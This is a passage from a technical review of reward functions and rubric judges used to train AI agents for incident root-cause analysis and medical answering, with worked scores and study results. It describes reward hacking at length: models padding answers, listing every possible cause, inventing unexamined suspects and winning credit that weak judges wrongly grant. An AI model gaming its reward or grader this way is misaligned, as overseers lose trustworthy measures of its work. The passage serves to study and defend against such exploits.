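A judge can be right about such an anomaly and still credit a false cause. In the sentence "cart restarted at 14:02 and slowed checkout", the restart is a tool reading and the slowdown is an inference. If GSAR's judge separates the two and finds no support for the inference, the pair scores 1.0 ÷ 1.6, or 0.63. If it treats the sentence as one grounded claim, the score is 1. Kamelhar warns that the method fails on sentences that mix observation with inference unless something splits them first.

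Even complete evidence doesn't guarantee the right conclusion. In Cloud-OpsBench, Qwen3-14B collected all the required evidence and still gave a wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of the shop cases. Kwok and colleagues built ten tasks from real user reports of database queries that answered the wrong question. On these tasks, GPT-5 inspected every object on the evidence path but blamed the wrong one in 30% of runs, and GPT-5 mini did so in 55%.

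To test causation, a judge has to check whether the evidence would look different if the incident had a different cause. For example, errors in checkout's log that mention payment could come from a fault in payment or in a database that payment uses. A grader could also hide a key piece of evidence and see whether the diagnosis changes, as Kwok and colleagues have tried in a small pilot with one model. This would show whether the diagnosis depended on that evidence, but not whether the agent interpreted it correctly.

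Of these four projects, only DataTrace tested answers designed to pass a check without a diagnosis, and that check assessed repairs rather than evidence. Kwok and colleagues applied crude patches that removed duplicate records or filled in missing values without looking for a fault. At least one patch restored the correct output in 51% of 53 tasks, but the patches located the cause in only 6%. They scored close to zero on the evidence measures because they involved no investigation. An agent that inspected every object in the pipeline would be a much harder test of those measures, since its evidence recall would always be 1.

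## ORACL and OpsLLM: rewards used to train root-cause models

ORACL's reward has to handle lists of causes, whereas the data-pipeline agent that Kwok and colleagues trained could submit only one. *ORACL* (Bai, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that finds the bottleneck in a slow application and then decides how much processor time and memory each service should get. The model reads a text summary of the system and writes its answer in four parts: observations, possible faults, the predicted effects of changing resources, and root causes. A program takes the diagnosis from the last part, which can name several services.

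Bai and colleagues first trained the model to imitate annotated examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward made up mostly of the terms below.

### ORACL's reward, term by term

The reward for a correct diagnosis starts from a base:

base = α × pod match + (1 − α) × F + δ, if at least one named cause is true

The pod match is the precision of the pods named. It doesn't depend on whether the model blamed the right resource, such as memory or disk, and its weight α is small. F is the F-score with β above 1, which weights recall more than precision. The last term, δ, is a fixed bonus for any hit, no matter how many false causes the model also names.

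A penalty then applies to the base:

reward = base − d × max(0, missed causes − tolerance)

Bai and colleagues introduce this penalty to discourage "excessive guessing", but a few paragraphs later they say that it discourages missing too many true causes. The formula counts only missed causes, not false ones, so extra guesses can prevent the penalty but never trigger it. When an incident has one cause, a tolerance of one or more means the penalty never applies. With a tolerance of zero, missing that cause lowers the reward by d, so the penalty works like a second bonus for a hit.

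The table applies the reward to the failed checkout with β = 2. The other constants are only for illustration: α = 0.1, δ = 0.2, d = 0.2 and a tolerance of zero.

| Services blamed | Expected F-score | Expected base | Expected reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Payment, cart | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Payment, cart, shipping | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Payment, cart, shipping, currency | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

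On the F-score alone, a list of three names scores highest. With β = 1, two names were best, and with β = 0.5, one. Adding only the bonus for any hit makes the full shotgun list score highest, and adding the penalty widens its lead over the focused report.

A penalty for each false name would reverse this. Adding cart to the report raises the expected F-score by 0.14 and the expected number of false names by 0.75, from 0.60 to 1.35. Naming payment alone therefore becomes the best choice only when the penalty exceeds 0.14 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.19. Between about 0.04 and 0.19, the best report names payment and cart. Including the bonus and the missed-cause penalty raises the threshold for naming payment alone to about 0.29. The false-name penalty might also have less effect in training than this arithmetic suggests, because ORACL's training method, like group relative policy optimization, divides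 by the spread of rewards within a group.

The same reward can favor hedging inside one service. Suppose that, given the evidence the model has, the fault is certain to be in payment and equally likely to be in processor, memory or disk. If each pairing of a pod with a resource counts as one cause, naming one resource has an expected F-score of 0.33 and naming all three has 0.71, while the pod match is perfect in both cases.

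### When missing a cause is worse

Favoring recall is reasonable for some operators, and it suits ORACL's job of allocating resources. If the model misses the service that is short of memory, customers keep waiting, whereas if it also names a healthy service, the system may waste some money on memory that service doesn't need. When several copies of ORACL disagree about an application, the system picks the decision that provides more resources.

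Suppose checking a healthy service wastes ten minutes and missing the true cause prolongs the outage by M minutes. Naming shipping, which has a 15% chance of being the cause, is worthwhile if 0.15 × M is more than 0.85 × 10, so M must be above 57. For currency, at 10%, M must be above 90. An operator who expects a missed cause to prolong the outage by two hours should therefore want all four names. But this reasoning justifies a list only when acting on a false name does little harm. Restarting a healthy database during an outage, for example, is riskier than giving it more memory.

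Other parts of ORACL's design discourage careless lists. The model must consider whether changing a suspect's resources would help before it settles on root causes, a step Bai and colleagues intend to weed out false candidates. The reward also subtracts up to one point when a correct answer is too long. However, wrong answers lose nothing for length, and listing four service names adds very little.

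Bai and colleagues don't report how many causes the trained model lists per answer, so it is unknown whether it over-lists. Their comparison with other methods counted only each method's most confident prediction, so a model that always named four causes could score the same as one that named only one, if its first choice was equally good. In that comparison, ORACL had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.83, while GPT-4o, given the same kind of prompt, had 0.83 and 0.77. They also report no experiment that removes a term from the reward.

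### What similar rewards did in other fields

Outside incident analysis, models in several training runs learned to give extra answers when the reward did too little to discourage them. *A²Search* (2025) trained a model to answer ambiguous questions, which can have more than one valid answer. One version of its reward was 0.8 plus 0.2 times the F1 score, so nearly all the credit came from having at least one match. The model quickly learned to list many answers. Under that reward, the focused report on the failed checkout would have an expected score of 0.40, and the shotgun report 0.79.

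This is the closest parallel to ORACL's bonus, but it doesn't show that every such bonus is ruinous. When F1 determined 0.4 of the reward instead of 0.2, the model in *A²Search* settled on a moderate number of answers, even though a match alone still earned more than half the credit. So the size of δ relative to the F-score matters a great deal.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to critique answers as human reviewers would. When the reward measured recall of the humans' points, the model wrote far too many critiques. Its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell, which is reward hacking. Switching the reward to F1 helped for a while, but after long training the model began repeating identical critiques. Telling the judge to check for repetition first fixed this.

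Repeated answers affect the score only if the grader treats answers as a list rather than a set. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use chemistry software and had to deal with what they call tool spamming. One of their rewards applies F1 to the list of calls, so a repeated call lowers precision. An incident grader would need the same rule for a report that lists payment as the cause three times in different words.

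*Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies the F-score to rubric rewards in general. Recall measures how much of the rubric the answer covers, and precision measures how much of the answer is necessary and factually correct. Padding can therefore lower the score even when it names no false cause. ORACL's formula can penalize extra causes but not this kind of padding, and its β above 1 makes the penalty for extra causes mild.

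### OpsLLM's gates

In *OpsLLM*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to reward good reasoning as well as correct answers. They trained models of three sizes to diagnose faults in cloud applications from a prepared summary of the anomalies. In earlier tests, they had seen other models name the right component but put the fault at the wrong level, for example by attributing it to a whole service when only one of its pods was faulty.

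A small scoring model grades the reasoning on five criteria, worth one point each:

- Evidence grounding: the claims rest on anomalies in the input.
- Topology consistency: the fault spreads along real connections, in the right direction.
- Causal completeness: the chain from fault to symptoms has no unexplained leaps.
- Prediction support: the reasoning supports the final answer.
- Logical consistency: the reasoning contains no contradictions or invented evidence.

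OpsLLM uses gates that withhold the reasoning points until the answer meets certain conditions. If it added these points directly to the answer's score, a persuasive explanation of the wrong fault could earn most of them. With the gates, a response can't make up for failing one criterion by doing well on another.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model earns one point for the format, one for the right level and one for the right component. It can earn the five reasoning points only if the component is correct. The second stage begins once the average reward has levelled off above 3/8, the score for a correct component with no reasoning points. This stage adds a point for the fault type and awards reasoning points only if both the component and the type are correct.

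The table shows how three answers would score, assuming each has the right format and level. The last column gives the second-stage score without the gate on the reasoning points.

| Answer | First stage | Second stage | Second stage, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong component, 5 points for reasoning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Right component, wrong fault type, 5 points for reasoning | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
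| Right component and fault type, 1 point for reasoning | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The gate puts both well-written wrong answers well below the poorly explained right one, which they would otherwise beat. (The paper's equation is stricter than its description and would give no reward to an answer that fails the gate.) The first stage is the weak spot, because a fluent account of payment running out of memory earns full marks there even though the real fault is a wrong port. The second stage has to undo any habit this creates.

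The gate also protects training from the scoring model's limits. He, Chen and colleagues trained the scoring model on 8,075 explanations, each written by a model that had been told the correct component and fault type. The scoring model therefore had no training examples that argued for a false cause, and there is little reason to trust its scores for explanations that do. Its scores agreed closely with those of two experts on 200 explanations (a rank correlation of 0.88), but those 200 came from its training set. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that it can score new explanations accurately, and weaker evidence that it can score explanations a policy has learned to write for a high score.

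### One component, one fault type

OpsLLM's output format rules out a shotgun diagnosis. In the evaluation, the model must give exactly one component and one fault type, and both must match the ground truth word for word. An answer like "a degraded dependency in the checkout path" would be marked wrong. The model could still discuss every service in its reasoning, since none of the five criteria measures how many suspects it considers.

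This defence is simple and effective, but it prevents the model from reporting two interacting faults or uncertainty about whether the fault is in payment or cart. It suits single injected faults better than the incidents Cook had in mind.

The trained models did much better than the ones they started from. On 300 new faults in the online shop used for training, the largest model's accuracy rose from 8.7% to 79.0%, and on an outside test set it rose from 6.0% to 32.3%. Those gains come from imitation and reinforcement learning together, so they don't measure what the gates contributed.

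He, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer, but they give no figures for it. When they rewarded format, component and fault type together, without the scoring model or the staged design, accuracy improved only a little. The model kept giving partly correct answers, which earned steady credit. Adding the reasoning score and the staged reward helped. They also report no over-listing, which the format would have kept out of the answer anyway.

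Partial credit can be useful. In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026) learned from judges' scores of ITBench investigations. They could use an all-or-nothing score for the root cause or an F1 score for the path of the failure. They found it valuable to consider the path as well as success or failure, and one of their signals was the average of the two scores.

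### ThinkFL: the nearest direct case

No published work on training models for incident analysis appears to report a model that learned to list every possible cause. The nearest observation is in *ThinkFL* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models to investigate failures and return a ranked list of suspects.

Their first reward was the reciprocal of the true cause's rank: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third. Adding another name to the bottom of the list never lowers this reward. In the failed checkout, its expected value rises from 0.40 for one name to 0.60 for four. Yet the larger model, with eight billion parameters, wrote shorter and shorter answers, and both models tended to skip the investigation and guess in a single step. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the larger model's average reward fell during training and the smaller one's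 stayed flat at 0.38. Reward hacking should raise the reward, so this looks more like failed training. It is also a reason not to assume that a policy will find the strategy with the highest expected reward.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the reciprocal with a gentler scale that subtracts a tenth of a point for each place the true cause falls below the top of the list. This favors long lists even more. If a list that omits the true cause earns nothing, the expected score rises from 0.40 for naming one cause to 0.82 for naming four.

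During training, Zhang and colleagues saw models name causes that appeared nowhere in the models' own investigations, which resembles a shotgun diagnosis. Models also named the same cause more than once. The researchers attribute both behaviors to small models inventing things when given unfamiliar data, and they don't report how often either happened. Repeating a cause can't raise a score based on rank, which supports their explanation for the repetition. But naming a service the model never examined can raise the score, so the reward may have encouraged models to do that.

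They added a penalty based on the share of the list that is unsupported or repeated, but its overall weight is only 0.2. If unsupported names have a weight of 1 within the penalty, a list of one properly investigated service, payment, and three unexamined ones loses 0.15 and still has an expected score of 0.67. A model could also avoid the penalty by looking at each service once. Zhang and colleagues don't report results without the penalty.

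Their results hint at how the gentler scale affected the model. On one of the six datasets, the last stage of training, which used the full reward, lowered the share of failures with the true cause ranked first from 61.1% to 49.3%, but raised the share with it in the top three from 63.8% to 86.7%. A reward that gives nearly as much credit for third place as for first could easily have this effect. On four of the other datasets, however, both shares rose, so the model was also getting better at finding causes. Zhang and colleagues don't report how long the lists were before and after this stage, which would help show how much of the gain came from listing more candidates.

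## Scale AI's medical and science runs: what models learn from rubric rewards

The best measurements of how rubric rewards change a model's answers come from medical and science runs that Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in May 2026. The reward was a weighted checklist of the kind an incident-analysis agent would face, but none of the prompts concerned incidents, and the models answered from memory instead of collecting evidence.

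Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with group relative policy optimization. The prompts came from RubricHub, a collection of questions with rubrics written by language models. In both medicine and science, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Each of these four setups was run only once, so how much the results would vary between repeated runs is unknown.

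A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers with the same rubrics and instructions. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. When it erred, it mostly gave credit that the panel refused. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

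The panel is an imperfect stand-in for human graders. Mahmoud and colleagues tested all the judges on about 3,200 criteria per field that medical or science experts had marked as pass or fail. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge scored 80 and the weak judge scored 75 or 76. The panel is therefore clearly a better guide than the weak judge, but when it disagrees with the strong judge, the strong judge may be right.

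### Credit that all three panel members reject

To measure how much of the model's progress was real, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge began to accept during a given stretch of training. They defined

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly accepts 100 criteria and all three panel members reject 65 of them, the rate is 65%. A criterion that only two members reject does not count, which makes the measure conservative.

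With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level, because a judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly accept some criteria it had previously rejected, whatever the model does. But the rise could mean either that the model is winning more false credit or that it is running out of real improvements to make. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the answers rose from 25% to 38% by step 250, then fell to 36% by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The extra credit after step 250 therefore did not reflect better coverage of the rubric.

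The same reversal appears on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 but ended at 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and kept nearly all of it. Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

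Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar split in newer models, also using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Some of them work at Scale AI, so this is not a fully independent check. When they tested an eight-billion-parameter model on HealthBench's hard questions during training, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Ignoring a random half of each rubric's criteria at every training step raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This makes it harder for a model to rely on any single criterion, but it can't add a penalty missing from the rubric.

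### How a judge gives credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain which requirement the training judge had failed to enforce each time it wrongly credited a criterion. A smaller model then sorted the explanations into three families. The incident examples in the table are invented for illustration.

| Family | Share | What the judge does | Example from an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
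| Partial satisfaction | 36.0% | Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | The cause is a wrong port in payment and a missing fallback in checkout. The report mentions only the port. |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | Fills in something the answer never stated | The rubric requires the explanation that retries prolonged the overload. The report says only that the overload continued after traffic fell. |
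| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Accepts something related as the thing itself | The fault is in payment's database. The report blames the payment service. |

The shares are close, so fixing one kind of error would leave most of the problem. Partial satisfaction is probably the easiest to reduce, by splitting each two-part criterion into two criteria. Telling the judges to answer no if any part of a criterion was missing was not enough to prevent it.

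A hedged root cause benefits from the other two families. "A degraded dependency in the checkout path" earns credit if the judge fills in the missing component or treats a general description as a specific one. A shotgun diagnosis that includes the true cause earns credit without either mistake, so a better judge will still credit it unless the rubric gives grounds for marking it down.

### Preferred with the rubric, rejected without it

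The medical run with the strong judge produced the most important result for incident analysis. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel two answers to each of 500 prompts, one from the untrained model and one from the trained model. The judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

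The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubric caused more of this failure than the judge did. The model's answers became more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but worse in almost every other way. Training with the weak judge did more damage, lowering the overall rating GPT-5.4 gave the answers by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong judge. The science run with the strong judge came closest to matching the untrained model, but GPT-5.4 still preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 37.6% of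 the time.

However, the judges without a rubric were told to consider conciseness as one of the five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Without that instruction, they might have scored the trained model higher. Their preference for the untrained model is still informative, because an engineer reading a diagnosis during an outage would want much the same thing. Outside Scale AI's work, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in clinical consultation. It connects the problem to the practice of adding criteria together.

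### Ninety percent of the weight on things to include

To explain the split, Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by leaving out something undesirable, carried 8.6%. The table shows how often the untrained and trained models met each kind.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Untrained | Trained |
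|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no false statement | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a particular error or addition | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gains came on disclaimers and topic mentions, which take a sentence each and require little knowledge of the case. Specific facts, which carry about half the weight, improved much less. Overall, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

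With these weights, the slip hardly affected the reward. The gain on presence criteria raised the average score by about 13.4 points, and the loss on absence-based criteria lowered it by about 0.2. Even if the trained model had violated every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through training and found that answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false was essentially unrelated to the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), so the extra false claims seem to have come mainly from answers making more claims overall.

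Lengthening a list of root causes would hurt its accuracy more than lengthening a medical answer. A medical answer can always add another true fact, so its accuracy can hold steady as it grows. But when an incident has only one cause, every other cause on the list is false.

Another measurement by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests why longer answers score higher. When they put the rubric in the untrained medical model's instructions, the panel's score for its answers rose from 25% to 75%, about twice the best score achieved by training with the weak judge. The model could already write most of what the rubric rewarded but lacked the list of facts the rubric's writer had chosen. One way to cover an unknown list is to include more facts that might be on it, as a shotgun diagnosis does. This explanation is an inference from the scores, since they did not test the model's strategy.

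They used the same comparison to decide when to stop training, measuring how much more probability the model gave these rubric-guided answers with the rubric than without it. The difference shrank while training was helping, then began to grow again with the weak judge. In the medical run, both this signal and the panel's score indicated that step 250 was the best place to stop, whereas the training judge's score favored the end. This is a useful warning for teams that can't afford a panel. But the signal tracks how well answers fit the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong thing. With the strong judge, the difference kept shrinking even as the answers became worse overall.

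### Does the imbalance cause the damage?

All of this evidence about the mechanism is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest changing the rubrics to see whether the answers change. Their comparison with HealthBench cannot settle the question. Absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 there, which they consider consistent with its better-balanced rubrics. But the model had not trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave the overall ratings did not see them, so the smaller fall must have another explanation, such as the different prompts.

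*Eat Your Precision*, from a separate team, ran the missing experiments. It compared several rewards, using the same base model and the medical part of RubricHub but a newer training judge. The last two columns show how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one, and the average answer length.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred | Characters |
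|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Coverage and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

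In one answer to a question about allergies and coughing, a model rewarded only for coverage gave its advice, ended with "Stay well!", and then added an extra note, a more detailed version of the answer and a guide to medication.

Only the reward differed between these runs, so they provide much stronger evidence than the correlations do that rewarding coverage alone damaged the answers. They also show that giving more weight to the existing absence-based criteria barely helps. The numbers from Scale AI's run support this. The trained model violated those criteria only slightly more often than before training, so if its answers had stayed the same, the criteria would have needed about 88% of the weight to cancel its advantage.

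The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They probably failed because violations after the first didn't lower the score any further, which is also why a single deduction for false causes fails.

The precision term counts each sentence instead. Each criterion in the rubric has one unit of credit, which the judge divides equally among the sentences that help meet it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the judge, and precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. In a diagnosis, three sentences that blame payment would each get a third of a unit from the criterion about the cause. A sentence that blames cart would get nothing and would lower precision, even if the rubric didn't list cart as a false cause.

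Part of the 68% may be because the reward closely matches the test, since the judge's instructions also favor concise and correct answers. A model rewarded directly for a judge's overall preference scored nearly as high, at 65.4%, but its recall was only 27.5%.

### Why errors are harder to list than contents

A rubric writer usually has a good answer to work from and can turn each fact in it into a criterion until all the facts are covered. Errors can't be listed this way, because they depend on what a particular model will write, and the list of possible errors is never complete. Training makes this harder, because a model can move to errors that the rubric doesn't cover.

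In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria, which describe errors to avoid, from their medical rubrics and got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, as with the full set. They suggest that writing good pitfalls requires anticipating a model's most common or serious failures, which is hard for another model. The pitfalls may still have helped, because HealthBench puts about three quarters of its weight on presence criteria and could easily miss an improvement in accuracy or brevity.

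Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. They collected 12,147 cases in which the answer that scored highest on a model-written rubric lost to a lower-scoring answer when a judge compared them without the rubric. In a third of the cases, the high-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized. One such answer, a market-entry report, treated the whole market as the company's revenue. Loosely worded criteria accounted for another 29% of cases, and rubrics that failed to reward good content accounted for at most 1%. A language model assigned these categories, but ordinary labelling errors can't explain the gap between a third and 1%.

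Dai and colleagues also tested rubrics before using them. A model that could see the rubric wrote the most useless answer it could while meeting as many criteria as possible, and the same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. A rubric passed only if the honest answer scored at least 0.20 higher. Nearly 99% of the rubrics failed. After a first repair during training, the model found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, so fixing rubric errors one at a time is slow. The test would suit incident rubrics well, with a shotgun report as the useless answer and a focused report as the honest one.

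### A rubric written from a postmortem

A postmortem can also serve as a good answer from which to write a rubric. It describes the true cause in detail and might mention one or two suspicions that proved false. In November 2025, an outage at the internet company Cloudflare made many large websites unreachable. According to Cloudflare, a file used by its bot-detection system doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, which then failed. Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* traces the problem to a change in database permissions. Cloudflare's engineers had first suspected a flood of hostile traffic.

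A rubric based on this account might award 4 points for the permissions change, 3 for the oversized file and 3 for the size limit, and deduct 4 for blaming an attack. A report that names all three true elements scores 10 out of 10, even if it also blames an expired certificate, a routing error and a faulty software release. The rubric deducts points only for blaming an attack, because Cloudflare's engineers had considered that cause and the postmortem had no reason to mention the others.

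False causes are easier to penalize in incident analysis than in medical advice because a system has a limited number of components. If the ground truth is complete, a single rule can treat every component outside it as a false cause. SREGym's checks for false causes carry a third of the weight, about four times the share of absence-based criteria in RubricHub's medical rubrics. But a shotgun report that blames four services still passes SREGym, so giving these checks more weight is not enough if a report can fail them and still reach the pass mark.

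General checks on reasoning can also catch errors that nobody listed. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* instructs human reviewers to go through the hypotheses in a diagnosis one by one, checking whether the supposed cause came after its effect, whether the model blamed a component that only observed the failure, and whether the proposed mechanism relies on a connection that doesn't exist. A diagnosis that lists more possible causes has to pass more of these checks. They would still miss a wrong but plausible cause, such as a service connected to checkout that restarted just before the outage.

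The rest of an incident report, including the impact statement, contributing factors and recommended follow-up, is more like medical advice because it has no short list of right answers. A rubric for these parts will probably consist mostly of presence criteria. If an incident agent learned as Scale AI's medical model did, the quickest gains would come from stock sentences such as "add an alert for this condition" and "review the rollback procedure". These are the closest equivalent of the medical disclaimers, for which the share of criteria met rose from 26% to 60%.

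## The clinical consultation experiment: summed criteria against criteria that must hold together

Mahmoud and colleagues traced the decline in answer quality mainly to what the rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, examines how the reward combines the criteria. In its experiment, changing only how the verdicts were combined into a score, while keeping the wording of the medical rubrics the same, recovered about a third of the lost quality. This matters for incident rubrics because combining criteria differently is easier than predicting every false cause an agent might name.

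### Higher coverage, worse answers

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with group relative policy optimization on the medical part of RubricHub, using a weighted sum as the reward. They ran each setup three times.

They then scored the models on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage uses criteria written for each individual conversation and is the score such studies usually report. Appropriateness uses criteria that practising physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria measure whether an answer makes the right decision for the person asking, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

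Training on summed criteria raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved checkpoints, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

One user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires an emergency referral concise enough not to distract the user from seeking care. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. An incident report that doesn't mention the payment service's wrong port until its third page would fail a responder in the same way.

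DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, assigned both scores. Its agreement with physicians on the appropriateness criteria was 0.62, close to the 0.65 average between physicians. When shown no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs each decided, respectively.

### Equal pay for unequal work

A weighted sum gives the same credit for a criterion however hard it is to meet, so the easiest criteria are the rational ones to target. In clinical consultation, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct decision about urgency, even though the model can easily write the reminder but can't reliably make the decision.

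This argument is about what raises the reward, and it doesn't prove that training will find the criteria that are easiest to meet. But a prediction follows from it that the researchers could check before training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained models do, and scored them again. The table gives the average change in reward, in points out of 100, under the sum and under two of the alternatives they tested later. The last column is an analogy, since all the edited answers were medical.

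| Edit | Summed | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric | Equivalent in an incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | Add "connection pool exhaustion" with no evidence |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | Add "database problems" |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | Recommend switching to the backup database when the main one is healthy |
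| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | Delete the instruction to correct payment's port |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | Reword the same diagnosis |

Rewording an answer changes its reward by about a point, so changes of that size mean little. When the criteria are summed, only naming an item has a clearly larger effect. Removing the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, so an answer that lost its most important sentence and gained an unexplained term would probably score higher than before.

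The analogy is weakest for the edit that gained the most points, because an incident rubric that deducts points for false causes would give less credit for an unexplained extra cause.

### Groups of criteria and failure clauses

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into between two and five groups and gives credit for a group only if everything in it holds. In outline:

group score = 1 if every criterion in the group holds, otherwise 0

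reward = sum of (group weight × group score) ÷ sum of the group weights

A group's weight is the total of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. A penalty criterion holds if the answer avoids the behaviour it describes.

This changes what each criterion is worth. If the criteria hold independently of each other, making one of them more likely raises the expected reward at a rate of

(group weight ÷ total weight) × the product of the other criteria's probabilities

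Suppose a group carries 40% of the weight and has four equally weighted criteria. If the criteria are summed, meeting one adds 0.10 to the score. If the group scores only when all four hold, meeting one adds an expected 0.003 when the other three each hold 20% of the time, and 0.29 when they each hold 90% of the time. Meeting one criterion in isolation therefore adds almost nothing, but meeting the last missing one adds far more than it would in a sum.

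However, grouping gives little guidance to a model that is far from completing any group. With all the criteria in one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers compared during training. Under group relative policy optimization, the model learns nothing from such a set.

Grouping covers only what the criteria mention, so ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause naming a condition that voids the group no matter how good the rest of the answer is. A language model writes each group once, before training, as a short paragraph that includes its failure clause. The judge reads each paragraph and returns a single yes or no, so in practice no program does any multiplication.

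In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups, covering urgency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The group on possible causes carries about half the weight. An answer fails this group if it gives only harmless explanations or states a definite diagnosis, so it has to list possible causes. A list is sensible when nobody has examined the patient. An incident agent can examine the system, so the equivalent clause in its rubric would have to discourage a list.

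### Buying back a deduction

In a summed rubric, an answer can offset any deduction by adding something else that earns credit. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model to award 5 points for an essential fact and 1 or 2 for an optional detail, and to deduct only 1 or 2 for a pitfall. One or two optional details can therefore make up for a serious mistake.

A failure clause removes all the credit its group would have earned, however much that is, and nothing else in the group can restore it. But the groups' scores are still added together, so an answer that voids one group can earn credit in the others. *CARE* (2026), another method for training with rubrics, prevents this with a veto that sets the whole reward to zero if an answer breaks any of its rules against reward hacking.

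### What grouping recovered

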